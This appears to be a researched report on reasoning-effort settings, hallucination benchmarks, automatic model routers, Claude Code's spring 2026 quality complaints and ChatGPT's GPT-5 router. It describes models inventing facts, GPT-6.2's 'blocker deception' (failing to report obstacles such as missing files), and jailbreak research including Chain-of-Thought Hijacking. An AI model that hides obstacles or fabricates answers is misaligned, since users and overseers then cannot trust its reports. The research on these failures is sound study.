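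The gap between a fast mode and a reasoning mode can be much larger than the gap between two effort levels. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, launched in August 2025, gave separate results for the fast model and the reasoning model in ChatGPT. (A system card is the document in which a company reports a model's safety tests.) On the health benchmark HealthBench Hard, the fast model scored 25.5% and the reasoning model 46.2%. On a sample of typical ChatGPT prompts, with web search available, at least one major factual error appeared in 11.6% of the fast model's answers and 4.8% of the reasoning model's. The two models were trained separately, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap, and both are now well over a year old. Still, the results suggest that people with health questions gain more from switching from fast mode to reasoning than from raising the effort level of a model that is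 already reasoning.

Current models also improve little at the highest settings. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of its gain in capability by high effort, and that max often costs more than the level below it for only a small improvement. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, Fable 5.2 answered 77% of the questions correctly at high, 78% at extra high and 79% at max.

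The choice of model made more difference than reasoning effort in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), which tested how well models estimate quantities and judge their own uncertainty. The typical error was about 16–21% for Gemini Pro and 23% for Claude Opus, but more than 78% for two small models, Claude Haiku and GPT-5-nano. Effort had a statistically significant effect on the uncertainty scores of only four of the nine reasoning models. GPT-5.2 improved from low to medium effort but not from medium to high. Gemini and DeepSeek models appeared to do better at low effort only because they answered fewer questions, mostly the easier ones. Comparisons of effort levels therefore need to count unanswered questions as well as wrong answers.

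### Invented facts

In law, an invented fact is often a court case that doesn't exist, or a real case that doesn't support the argument. *HalluHard* (2026) tests for both. It starts with 950 questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and code, continues each as a conversation, and requires the model to cite a source for its factual claims. A checking system looks up the sources on the web. Even the best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an error rate of about 30%.

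On the legal questions, reasoning models invented clearly less than non-reasoning ones, although DeepSeek's reasoning and ordinary models didn't differ meaningfully. Raising a reasoning model's effort didn't consistently reduce invention further. One possible reason is that models with stronger reasoning wrote longer answers and cited more sources, which gave them more opportunities to get something wrong. A solicitor might prefer a short answer with three real cases to a long one with ten real cases and an invented one, so a higher setting may make the answer worse for them.

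*HalluWorld* (2026) asks models about a small simulated world whose true state the testers know, so there are no sources to check. The reasoning setting made little practical difference to how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave false answers. GPT-5.5 did so 4.8% of the time with reasoning off, 5.0% at low and medium, and 4.8% at high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 7.2% of the time without thinking and 8.1% at max.

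Reasoning models have had more trouble than other models with questions that have no answer. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining questions they couldn't answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist. Reasoning models were more likely than non-reasoning models to hold back when asked whether the thing existed, but they invented more when the wording implied that it did. The smaller gpt-oss model invented less at medium effort than at low, so extra effort wasn't the cause. The way companies train reasoning models may matter more than how long the models reason. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a research survey, describes growing evidence that reasoning models invent more, but also a dispute over whether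 this is still true after a full course of training.

A very high reasoning setting doesn't stop a model from giving a wrong answer when it could decline. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model does this, as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rest are questions it declined or answered only in part. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November the share was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at max effort and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. It was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

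These figures compare different models, so they don't show how turning Astra down to low effort would change its guessing rate, or which model is better overall. Astra answers more questions correctly than almost any other model, which leaves it fewer to guess on, and the tiny LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest guessing rates, at 8%. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort, and in October it reported 11% for the same model on high. The two figures were published at different times, so changes in the test or the model could explain the difference, but they give no reason to think that more effort lowers a model's guessing rate.

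### When longer reasoning makes the answer worse

Early reasoning models often did far more work than a question needed. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), Chen, Xu and colleagues found that such models used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary ones to add two and three. One gave the right answer but wasted money by working out the sum 13 times first.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Gema, Hägele and colleagues, found that accuracy on some tasks fell as models reasoned for longer, which is a more serious problem. In one task, a question said that someone had an apple and an orange, added that there was a 61% probability that the apple was a Red Delicious, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer is two, but Claude models of the time became more likely to be distracted by the irrelevant probability with longer reasoning. OpenAI's models were less easily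 distracted, but more likely to mistake a question for a famous puzzle it resembled. The tasks were designed to expose such failures, so they don't show how often these happened in normal use.

The problem persists in later models but seems confined to certain kinds of task. The clearest case in *HalluWorld* is questions about cause and effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 19.7% of these wrong without thinking, 25.0% at low effort and 27.1% at max, while GPT-5.5 stayed at about 25% at every setting. High effort made Sonnet's answers about cause and effect worse but reduced its mistakes about what was visible in the simulated world. Anthropic warns that max can lead Claude Opus 4.7 to overthink tasks with a fixed output format, such as filling in a form, and some tasks that don't need much intelligence.

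A model can also reach its token limit before it gives an answer. The smaller gpt-oss model tended to do this at medium and high effort on the *PhantomBench* questions about things that don't exist, because its working was so long. A person who chose a high setting to be safe could wait longer and get no answer.

None of this is a good reason to use low effort for important questions. The losses are mostly modest and depend on the task, while the gains from more reasoning on hard problems can be large. But Extra High won't necessarily fix a poor answer from High. If the model lacks a fact, more reasoning will help less than a web search, the relevant document or a model with broader knowledge.

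### Harmful requests and failed steps

More reasoning can make a model safer, because it has time to work out what a request is really for. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI attacked two early reasoning models with prompts meant to make them break their rules. As the models reasoned for longer, most kinds of attack succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The exceptions included some cases where it was unclear what the rules required.

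An attacker can also exploit long reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), Zhao, Fu and colleagues put a harmful request after a long, harmless puzzle. The more the model reasoned about the puzzle, the less likely it was to refuse the request. Both studies are about older models, but together they suggest that how much a model reasons matters less than whether it reasons about the risky part of the message.

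Reasoning can also change the wording of a refusal. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, gave fewer bare refusals (9%, down from 18%) and more often suggested what the person ought to do (61%, up from 48%), according to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026). But across the four models tested with and without reasoning, the measured features changed by only two percentage points on average, and in no consistent direction, so these effects probably come from how each company trained its model.

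Refusing is also the right response to a task that can't be done. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 programming requests that no code could satisfy. Of the responses, 54% contained made-up code and only 31% were refusals. The models wrongly refused just one of 1,547 requests that could be done. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, made something up on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model of the same size that doesn't reason. The Qwen model was built for programming, which may explain much of the gap. Even so, the DeepSeek model wrote out its reasoning and still usually failed to notice that the request was impossible.

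A similar failure occurs when a model hits an obstacle during a long task and doesn't mention it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed to report an obstacle, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, substantially reduced the omissions. These tests again compared models, not effort levels. Artificial Analysis found a related weakness at the maximum setting, where GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on questions about a body of code because it was more likely to leave out key facts. Whatever the setting, users who need to know what a model failed to do are better off asking it directly.

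### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many programmers said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Some suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had weakened the model to save money. On 23 April the company published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributed the decline to three separate changes, including a lower default effort setting.

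| Change | Dates | Anthropic's reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Old working deleted when a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Resuming a session would be faster | A bug went on deleting it at every later turn |
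| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Claude Opus 4.7 was wordy | One set of tests fell by 3% |

Anthropic chose the medium default as a deliberate trade-off. In its tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent than high on most tasks but much faster. It also made users' allowances last longer. When complaints began, Anthropic added notices and a selector to show users they could raise the effort, but most stayed on medium. This fits the research on defaults, and it means the company had in effect chosen the effort level for most users. Anthropic now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff". After the reversal, the default was extra high on Opus 4.7 and high on other models.

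The deletion bug was a different kind of fault. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning during a session, so the reasons for each change remain available. The bug steadily deleted that reasoning while Claude continued the task, which made it repeat itself and make odd choices. Raising the effort setting would have produced more reasoning, but the bug would have deleted most of it.

Programmers noticed this from how the tool behaved. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes an analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. The analysis found that Claude used to read several files before changing code but had begun editing almost at once, and that it made more mistakes and needed more correction. This is roughly what one would expect at a lower effort level, where Claude makes fewer tool calls and goes straight to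 acting.

The changed default may not fully explain the shift, because Laurenzo dated its start to late February, before the default changed. Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason, in early February, and that may have contributed. Laurenzo also linked the decline to shallower thinking. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, replied that Anthropic had only stopped showing the full working, so Laurenzo had probably misread some of the data. His objection to the measurement of thinking is fair, but it doesn't explain why Claude was reading fewer files.

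Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained that Claude had been sloppy for two weeks even with effort set to max. The lower default can't explain that, because Papailiopoulos had overridden it. The deletion bug might explain it, since it was active for part of that period.

Anthropic and its users also disagreed about whether the company had been open about the change. Anthropic had listed the lower default in its record of updates, and Cherny said that a pop-up in Claude Code had announced it. Many users said that nobody had pointed it out to them. People on the Pro versions of Cowork and the Claude desktop app had a stronger complaint because, according to Nolan, they couldn't change the default at the time. Anthropic denied ever weakening its models on purpose. Its account makes that believable, but a lower default saves computing power whatever the reason for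 it, so outsiders couldn't tell the company's motive from the answers.

Anthropic also had trouble seeing the problem, because the three changes affected different groups of users at different times and together looked like a general, patchy decline. At first the company couldn't distinguish the reports from ordinary complaints, and neither its own tests nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the faults. The developer Simon Willison read the account the next day and concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the models weren't to blame. Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits and promised to have more staff use the public version, to test changes to Claude's instructions more widely and to introduce risky ones gradually.

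Anthropic still uses medium as a default. Developers who don't set an effort level get medium on Claude Opus 5.5, whereas they got high on Opus 5. This may be sensible, because newer models can often do at medium what older ones did at high. But a developer who relies on the default and changes only the model's name in a program also lowers the effort by one level, and has to read the documentation to learn this.

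## How an automatic router picks a model

*LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) represents a router as a function *R*(*x*) that takes a prompt *x* and returns one model from a list. Some routers also return a limit on the answer's length. A router usually has to predict how well each model would answer, unlike the classifiers that look for dangerous requests. Most routers have to make this prediction before any model has tried to answer.

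### Two rules for choosing

A router choosing between a strong model and a weak one can estimate the probability that the strong model will give the better answer, and use the strong model if that probability reaches a threshold. *RerouteGuard* (2026) calls the threshold α. If α is 0.7 and the router estimates the probability at 0.6, the weak model answers. Raising α saves money by sending more messages to the weak model, but it lowers the quality of the answers.

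The other common rule works for any number of models. The router gives each one a score,

predicted quality − λ × cost,

and picks the highest. The number λ (lambda) sets how much quality the company will give up to save money. Agrawal and Gupta tried three values on 5,193 test questions, with 11 models to choose from. The best single model was a 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Method | Average score | Total cost |
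|---|---|---|
| Router, λ = 0 | 84.3% | $5.78 |
| Router, λ = 1,000 | 79.4% | $1.41 |
| Router, λ = 100,000 | 74.3% | $0.83 |
| GPT-4 for every question | 81.2% | $17.24 |

With λ set to 0, the router ignored cost, yet it cost only a third as much as GPT-4 because cheaper models were often at least as likely to be right. All 11 models are now old, so the general pattern matters more than the exact figures.

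When there are only two models, the second rule sends a question to the strong one if the predicted gain in quality exceeds λ times the extra cost. In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) derive this rule from the aim of reaching a quality target as cheaply as possible. They also show that it differs from using the cheapest model that is good enough. Suppose the strong model raises the chance of a right answer from 79% to 80% on one kind of question, and from 81% to 100% on another. If "good enough" means 80%, the company pays for the strong model to gain one point on the first kind, but misses a gain of 19 points on the second by using the weak model because it is already good enough.

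How much a router saves depends on the price gap between the models and on the share of questions that go to the strong one. If the strong model costs 25 times as much as the weak one and gets 5% of the questions, the average cost is 0.05 × 25 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.2 times the weak model's cost. Sending every question to the strong model would cost about 11 times as much as that. Real savings may be much smaller, because hard questions tend to need long answers. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, 2% of questions go to the strong model. This cuts costs by a factor of about 17 if all answers are equally long, but only by about 1.5 if those questions use 100 times as many tokens as the rest.

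### How routers make their predictions

Some routers make no prediction. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) tested the open-source LiteLLM Router configured to distribute requests by load and spending limits, regardless of the prompt's content.

A similarity router keeps a record of past questions and which models answered them correctly. It converts a new message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the closest past questions. It then picks the model that did best on those, sometimes after subtracting a penalty for cost. This method can choose badly for the question about ibuprofen, ramipril and a water tablet. If the closest past questions are about the maximum dose of ibuprofen, which a small model can answer, the router may send this one to the small model too.

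Learned predictors are small neural networks trained on the same kind of record. *LLMRank* describes each prompt with readable features, such as the type of task, its difficulty, the knowledge it requires and the expected form of the answer. The network combines these features with an embedding of the text to predict a score for every model. Readable features help a developer see why the router chose a model. Other learned routers are trained on people's votes between pairs of answers, which is useful when a question has no single right answer.

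A cascade tries the cheap model first, checks its answer, and calls the strong model only if the answer fails the check. If the cheap model costs 1 unit per question, the strong one costs 10, and the check is free, the average cost is 1 + (1 − *a*) × 10, where *a* is the share of cheap answers the check accepts. With 70% accepted, the average is 4 units. With less than 10% accepted, calling the strong model directly would be cheaper. People whose questions go on to the strong model also wait for two answers.

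The check can improve quality as well as save money. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine two models that are each right half the time, independently. Dividing the questions between them at random still gives 50% right answers. A cascade with a perfect check gives 75%, because the second model tries every question the first got wrong. Real checks are much weaker. A program can confirm that the total on an invoice is a number, but not that it is the right number. For a question about medicines there is usually no automatic check, so another model has to judge the answer, and it could overlook the same drug interaction the first model missed.

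*R2-Router* (Xue, Lou and colleagues, 2026) chooses a model and an output length together. An ordinary router uses one expected cost for each model, so it may rule out a strong model as too expensive even when a short answer from it would be affordable. R2-Router predicts each model's quality at 16 different length limits, scores every combination with the quality-minus-cost rule, and tells the chosen model to stay within its limit. In the researchers' tests, it matched the quality of earlier routers at a quarter to a fifth of the cost. When it was published, it also ranked first on the public *RouterArena* leaderboard (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). If a question needs a long answer, the predicted quality at short limits should be low, and the router will then allow more length. If that prediction is wrong, the router may set too short a limit, and the answer may leave out needed details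 such as the sentence about the water tablet.

### What a right answer is worth

These rules treat λ as a technical setting, but it also implies a value for a right answer. Suppose that the strong model costs 9 units more than the weak one, and that a right answer is worth *V* units more to the user than a wrong one. Using the strong model is worthwhile when

increase in the chance of a right answer × *V* > 9.

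If *V* is 50, the strong model has to add more than 9 ÷ 50, or 18 percentage points, but if *V* is 500, it has to add only more than 1.8. A medical question on which the strong model adds 15 points therefore meets the threshold when *V* is 500 but not when it is 50.

| Value of a right answer | Gain needed | Value of a 15-point gain | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 18 points | 7.5 units | Weak model |
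| 500 units | 1.8 points | 75 units | Strong model |

The two rows have the same models, prices and question difficulty, and differ only in the stakes. In the quality-minus-cost rule, λ is 1 ÷ *V*, so a company that uses one λ for every message values a right answer about a pub quiz the same as a right answer about three medicines.

In a cascade, the company has already paid for the cheap model's answer when it decides whether to call the strong model, so it should compare the gain with the strong model's full cost of 10 units. The thresholds become 20 points and 2 points. Elbakoury and colleagues found that a cascade calls the strong model too often if it uses the difference in cost between the two models instead.

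Published settings can imply that a right answer is worth very little. Agrawal and Gupta define cost in dollars per question, so in their "Balanced" setting (λ = 1,000), a right answer is worth a tenth of a cent. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) start from the price of a mistake instead. On difficult mathematics questions, they found that reasoning models were better value than ordinary ones once a mistake cost more than one cent. Even when a mistake cost only ten cents, a single large model often did better than a cascade. They conclude that people who automate meaningful work should usually use the most powerful model available. This is a strong argument against routing for important tasks, but it is weaker for a general assistant, where many messages matter little and people dislike waiting.

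The 15-point gain is made up, but medical models do differ by about this much. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI systems on medical consultations. The best system made potentially severe errors in 2.9% of cases, and the worst in 24.6%. Most of the severe errors were omissions, where the system failed to recommend something the patient needed.

### Routers that count the stakes

Few published routers consider how much harm a wrong answer could do. *LLMRank* and *R2-Router* weigh only quality against cost, and *MedRouter* (2026) chooses among specialist medical models to get more answers right. Even when a paper has "risk" in its title, the word can mean the chance of an error rather than the harm it would do. *RACER* (2026) calls its router risk-aware, but the risk it means is picking a model that can't answer correctly. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) chooses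 between a fast model and a thinking one while keeping the share of wrong answers below a limit. It needed 12–19% less computation than random switching with the same error rate, but it counted every wrong answer equally towards the limit.

The router in *Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a clear exception. A small model read the report for each of 300 software problems and rated how bad a failed fix would be, with documentation mistakes rated low, contained malfunctions medium, and corrupted data or security holes high. The router then sent the quarter of problems with the highest ratings to strong programming systems and the rest to weak ones.

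This router solved 51.1% of the high-consequence problems, compared with 29.0% for ranking by predicted difficulty and 19.4% for choosing at random. Across all problems, its success rate was almost the same as that of random choice (18.4% versus 18.0%).

Consequence had almost no correlation with difficulty, so a router that selects only for difficulty will miss many serious questions. Reasoning models don't make up for this by themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did only about 20% more thinking on high-consequence problems than on low-consequence ones, and the smaller Qwen3-8B showed no relationship between consequence and the amount of thinking.

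He and colleagues took their reference ratings from another AI model that had seen the correct fix, so they didn't measure real damage. Judged against those ratings, the small model never rated a high-consequence problem as low, but more than half of the problems it rated high were not high-consequence. The router ignored how much the strong systems would help because the researchers found no reliable way to predict it. It therefore uses only the stakes, whereas the formula in the medical example multiplies the stakes by the gain. On a set of mathematics problems, ranking by difficulty worked better than ranking by consequence.

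Severe harms are also hard to price. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) suggest pricing only failures with an obvious cost, such as a refund issued in error, and setting a maximum probability for the worst ones, such as a serious clinical error. A company then couldn't use savings elsewhere to justify exceeding the limit. *RADE* is a framework for judging whole systems, not a tested router, and someone would still have to choose the limits.

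An example from Elbakoury and colleagues shows why limits of this kind are needed. A strong model answers everything correctly, and a cheap one answers 99% correctly, but all the cheap model's mistakes are on one type of medication-interaction question. A company that sends everything to the cheap model meets a target of 99% of the strong model's quality, but everyone who asks that type of question gets a wrong answer. They recommend a separate target for each kind of question, or a fixed rule that sends certain kinds to the strong model whatever the router predicts. They say such rules are common for medical, legal, financial and security questions, although they don't name any products. If so, commercial routers may take more account of stakes than the research does. A fixed rule would also send a question about pharmacy opening hours to the strong model, but the extra cost is small.

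### How well routers choose

Research on routers grew quickly after OpenAI built one into ChatGPT with GPT-5, and most new methods came with results showing that they outperformed earlier ones. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routers under the same conditions, using about 400,000 recorded answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. Most of the leading methods performed about equally well.

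The tests of large commercial models gave more varied results. The best router beat GPT-5, the best single model, by up to 4% in average accuracy, and could match it at 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers did not beat GPT-5. The average accuracy of OpenRouter, a commercial service, was 24.7% lower than GPT-5's, though this may be partly because it chose from its own list of models.

All the routers did far worse than a perfect router, which would see every model's answer first and then pick a model that got the question right. The gap was largest on questions that only a few models could answer. One test had 410 questions that at most three models got right, and on those questions two of the leading routers picked a successful model less than a quarter of the time.

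In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same thing when they compared 21 methods on five sets of tests. The top five methods were on average 0.22 percentage points apart, while the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below perfect choice. Looking up similar past questions, one of the simplest methods, was among the top two on every set. Perfect choice is an unfair standard because it uses hindsight and benefits from lucky guesses, but luck explains little of the gap. When the researchers had each model answer ten times and took the majority result, about 93% of the gap remained on the set they checked.

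Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers, including Microsoft's Azure router and OpenRouter, in 14 settings. They compared them with a baseline that chose at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at high effort, in proportions that made the cost the same. None of the routers beat the baseline, and the worst was 10.5 points less accurate. Restricting the random choice to models that each router could use didn't change the result.

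These findings don't quite agree, since some routers in *LLMRouterBench* did save money without losing accuracy. One likely reason is that those routers had trained on questions from the same datasets as the test. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the router that came closest to the baseline was the only commercial one fitted to the researchers' own training questions. A company's users don't send questions from a known dataset, so the less favourable result is probably closer to ordinary use. But all of these tests rely heavily on benchmark questions, and Wang and colleagues used only single questions in English.

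### Why a large gap remains

Lu and colleagues think that routers mostly learn which models are strong on average, and learn very little about which model will succeed on a particular question. This would explain why different methods get such similar results. It would also explain the failures on questions that only one model can answer, because that model often doesn't have the best average.

A router can predict a model's average accuracy correctly and still save little money. Suppose the weak model is right 90% of the time and the strong one 99%, and the router can't tell one question from another. It predicts a 90% chance of success for the weak model on every question, which is accurate on average. But Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that to reach 98% overall, the company has to send about 89% of questions to the strong model, which saves only about a tenth of the cost. The router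 needs to predict which questions the weak model will get wrong.

More training doesn't seem to solve this. Lu and colleagues gave eight routers about ten times as much data, along with larger language encoders and further training, and accuracy rose by an average of 1.24 points. Wang and colleagues also found that ten times more data didn't help predict the difficulty of questions from unfamiliar sources. Both results suggest that the question often doesn't contain enough information to choose a model. Lu and colleagues propose letting models start on an answer before the router decides, which would cost more but would let the router judge the partial answers.

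The usual way of scoring routers causes some of the problem. A strong model helps most on moderately hard questions, since weak and strong models both get the easy ones right and both fail the hardest. A router designed to get the most accuracy for the money therefore gains little accuracy by sending the hardest questions to the strong model. Wang and colleagues think users would want the strong model to try anyway, though they acknowledge that this is a judgement rather than a finding. It seems right for important questions, because a failed attempt can still be partly useful.

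The same scoring favours questions with short answers, because the strong model can answer them cheaply. It also lets a router do well by recognising the type of question. A router trained on hard mathematics questions may send all mathematics to the strong model, including trivial sums. In most of the commercial routers, the choice of model depended heavily on which test a question came from and very little on its difficulty.

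Sometimes there is also little to gain from routing. Gemini 3.7 Flash was 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. When Wang and colleagues built their own router for this pair and made it respond to difficulty, it was no more accurate than choosing at random. Starting with two good models mattered more than how the router chose between them. But the average gap could still hide a large one on questions about medicines, and these tests didn't measure that.

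A router can use too little compute on a problem or too much, and an accuracy score doesn't separate these errors. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) tested routers that choose between ways of having models work on a problem, some of which use more compute than others. A simple rule used too little on 27.4% of the problems and too much on 12.5%. A language model acting as the router used too little on 18.0% and too much on 33.3%. It made more routing errors in total but solved more of the problems (73.8%, compared with 65.0% for the rule), using about two and a half times as many tokens. Which router is better depends on how serious a failure would be.

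### Measuring what users prefer

All these tests need an answer that someone can mark as right or wrong, but many messages to an assistant don't have one. For example, two farewell speeches can be equally accurate while one is much more useful to the person giving it. Lai, Hu and Ye (2026) argue in *RouteJudge* that tests of routers should therefore include user preferences, since people differ in how much they care about detail, tone, speed and cost.

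On their public website, a user enters a question and a spending limit, and several routers each recommend a model. The two models with the most recommendations answer, and the user votes on the answers without seeing the models' names, as on Arena. Each router that recommended one of the two models gets that model's score, and the other routers get no score for that question.

This method tests routers on questions people really ask. But a model that only one router recommends rarely appears, so a router gets little credit on the site for finding the one model able to answer. Lai and colleagues deal with this partly by reporting how often each router takes part.

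The users' votes also can't reflect errors they don't notice. Someone taking three medicines might well prefer a short, friendly answer that leaves out the danger to the kidneys. Preference is a good measure for a speech or a translation into one's own language, but people who know the subject need to mark the answers to health questions.

### Questions that look easy and models that change

The length of a message is a poor guide to its difficulty. Elbakoury and colleagues contrast "Is this contract valid?", which may take legal expertise, with a request to copy every email address from a long document, which is simple. The ibuprofen question, like the one about the contract, is harder than its length suggests. A router could classify it as a drug-interaction question and apply a fixed rule, but only if it identifies "water tablet" as a medicine.

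A router may also lack context. Nobody can judge "Is it still fine if I take two?" without the earlier messages, and a router that reads only the latest one will probably treat it as trivial. Reading the whole conversation takes more computation. So does changing models partway through, because the company's computers keep a model's processing of the earlier text in memory and have to repeat that work for a different model. The company therefore has a reason to stay with the model that started the conversation, even after the questions become harder.

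A router's predictions also depend on particular models and prices, and both change often. If the strong model becomes cheaper, the threshold should fall, even if neither model's answers have changed. Abbas and colleagues warn that a model update can silently change behaviour that a company had already tested. When OpenAI shortened the thinking time behind unchanged setting names in January 2026, any router trained on the earlier results would have overestimated how well those settings performed. When demand is heavy, a system close to its limits may also shorten the conversation it passes on or skip a check, so the same question could be handled less carefully.

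Attackers can also manipulate routers into choosing a different model from the one they would normally pick.

### The company's interest in the cheaper model

Even a router that predicts well may not choose the model the user would choose, because the company pays for the computing. Mahmood (2026) analyses this as a game in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*. The company has a standard model and a reasoning model, and decides which one gets a task first and whether to move the task to the reasoning model if the standard one fails. The user pays a flat subscription, so each attempt takes time but adds no charge. After a failure, the user can try again or give up, and a user who gives up may eventually cancel the subscription.

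If both models are worth the wait, the user keeps trying until one succeeds. The company then wants the lowest cost per success, and the user wants the shortest wait. In an invented example, the standard model costs the company 1 unit per try, takes 6 seconds and succeeds 40% of the time, while the reasoning model costs 3 units, takes 9 seconds and succeeds 90% of the time. The standard model costs 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 units per success and the reasoning model about 3.3, so the company picks the standard one. But the user waits an average of 15 seconds per success with the standard model and 10 with the reasoning model, so the user would be better off with the reasoning model.

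The disagreement is worse when only the reasoning model is worth the user's time. If few people cancel, the company's cheapest policy can be to use the standard model anyway and let users give up on their tasks. In the most extreme case, when losing a user's task costs the company less than completing it, the company saves money by deliberately slowing its models so that people use them less. Mahmood shows that this incentive exists under these assumptions, not that any company acts on it.

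In the game, users know when an answer has failed, which probably makes it too optimistic about questions like the one on ibuprofen. A failure that users notice costs the company money because they try again or leave, but a wrong answer that they believe costs it nothing further. The company therefore has the least financial reason to use the better model on questions where users can't judge the answer.

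Mahmood suggests that companies could guarantee a level of service or let users bypass the router by choosing a model themselves. Mahmood also wants routers to estimate how much each task is worth to the user. The threat of cancelled subscriptions also helps. Letting users choose a model is the easiest of these proposals to offer, but it mainly protects people who already suspect that their question is hard.

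## What happened when ChatGPT chose for its users

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and gave ChatGPT a router, which picked a fast model or a reasoning model for everyone who kept the default setting. OpenAI removed the router from the Free and Go plans four months later, and from Plus and Pro in September 2026. This is the largest public trial of automatic routing so far, and it suggests that a default can greatly change which models people use. It is much harder to tell whether people got better answers, because OpenAI ran the trial as a product launch rather than an experiment.

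### How GPT-5's router worked

Before GPT-5, subscribers chose from a list that included GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. Sam Altman called the list a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). OpenAI promised in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that users would no longer need to choose the right model for a task.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer would need tools, and what the user had explicitly asked for, such as by typing "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data from real use, including when people switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often the answers were measurably correct. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of both models took over.

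Like votes on answers, data on switches and preferences can't reflect errors that users don't notice. If the fast model ignored the water tablet in the ibuprofen question, a user who didn't notice would have no reason to switch, and the router would learn that the fast model was good enough. Data on correctness could offset this, but only for questions whose answers someone could check. OpenAI didn't disclose the router's design, so outsiders can't tell how much weight each kind of data had.

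From the first day, subscribers could bypass the router by selecting GPT-5 Thinking. But OpenAI removed its older models from most people's pickers. It regarded the GPT-5 models as their successors, with the fast model replacing GPT-4o and the reasoning model replacing o3.

### The first week

The router failed as soon as it launched, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, and most people lost the older models without warning, though businesses on OpenAI's Team plan could keep using them for 60 days. The Decoder reported that subscribers could also send far fewer messages to a reasoning model than before.

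Complaints soon filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some people were upset because they had built their work around a particular model, or suspected that the router was now giving them cheaper ones. Others had become attached to a model's personality. In a post that received 10,000 upvotes, one user accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

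The anger had other possible explanations. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset because GPT-5 was "not noticeably better" than GPT-4. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected, but couldn't confirm, that the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models and joined the results, which would explain why some answers contradicted themselves.

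OpenAI quickly backed down, and on 12 August it let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking and returned GPT-4o to the picker for everyone on a paid plan. It also repaired the router, raised the limit on GPT-5 Thinking to 3,000 messages a week for Plus subscribers, and let users see which model had answered by hovering over a button. Three days later, it made GPT-5's default personality warmer because users had found it too reserved. OpenAI made so many changes in about a week that no one can tell from the reaction to them which complaint had mattered most.

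Altman still expected most people to want Auto. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* similarly distinguished novices, who might find the router simpler, from experts, who might choose better themselves and resent losing control. This seems reasonable, but the people who complained online were probably more often experts or devoted users than novices, so their complaints are poor evidence of how well the router suited everyone else.

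### How many people used a reasoning model

Shortly after the launch, Altman reported a large rise in the use of reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives these figures:

| Plan | Before GPT-5 | Shortly after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus | 7% | 24% |

Each percentage is the share of a plan's users who used a reasoning model on a given day, not the share of messages, which could be much lower. If 100 free users send ten messages each and seven of them get one reply from a reasoning model, that is 7% of users but 0.7% of messages.

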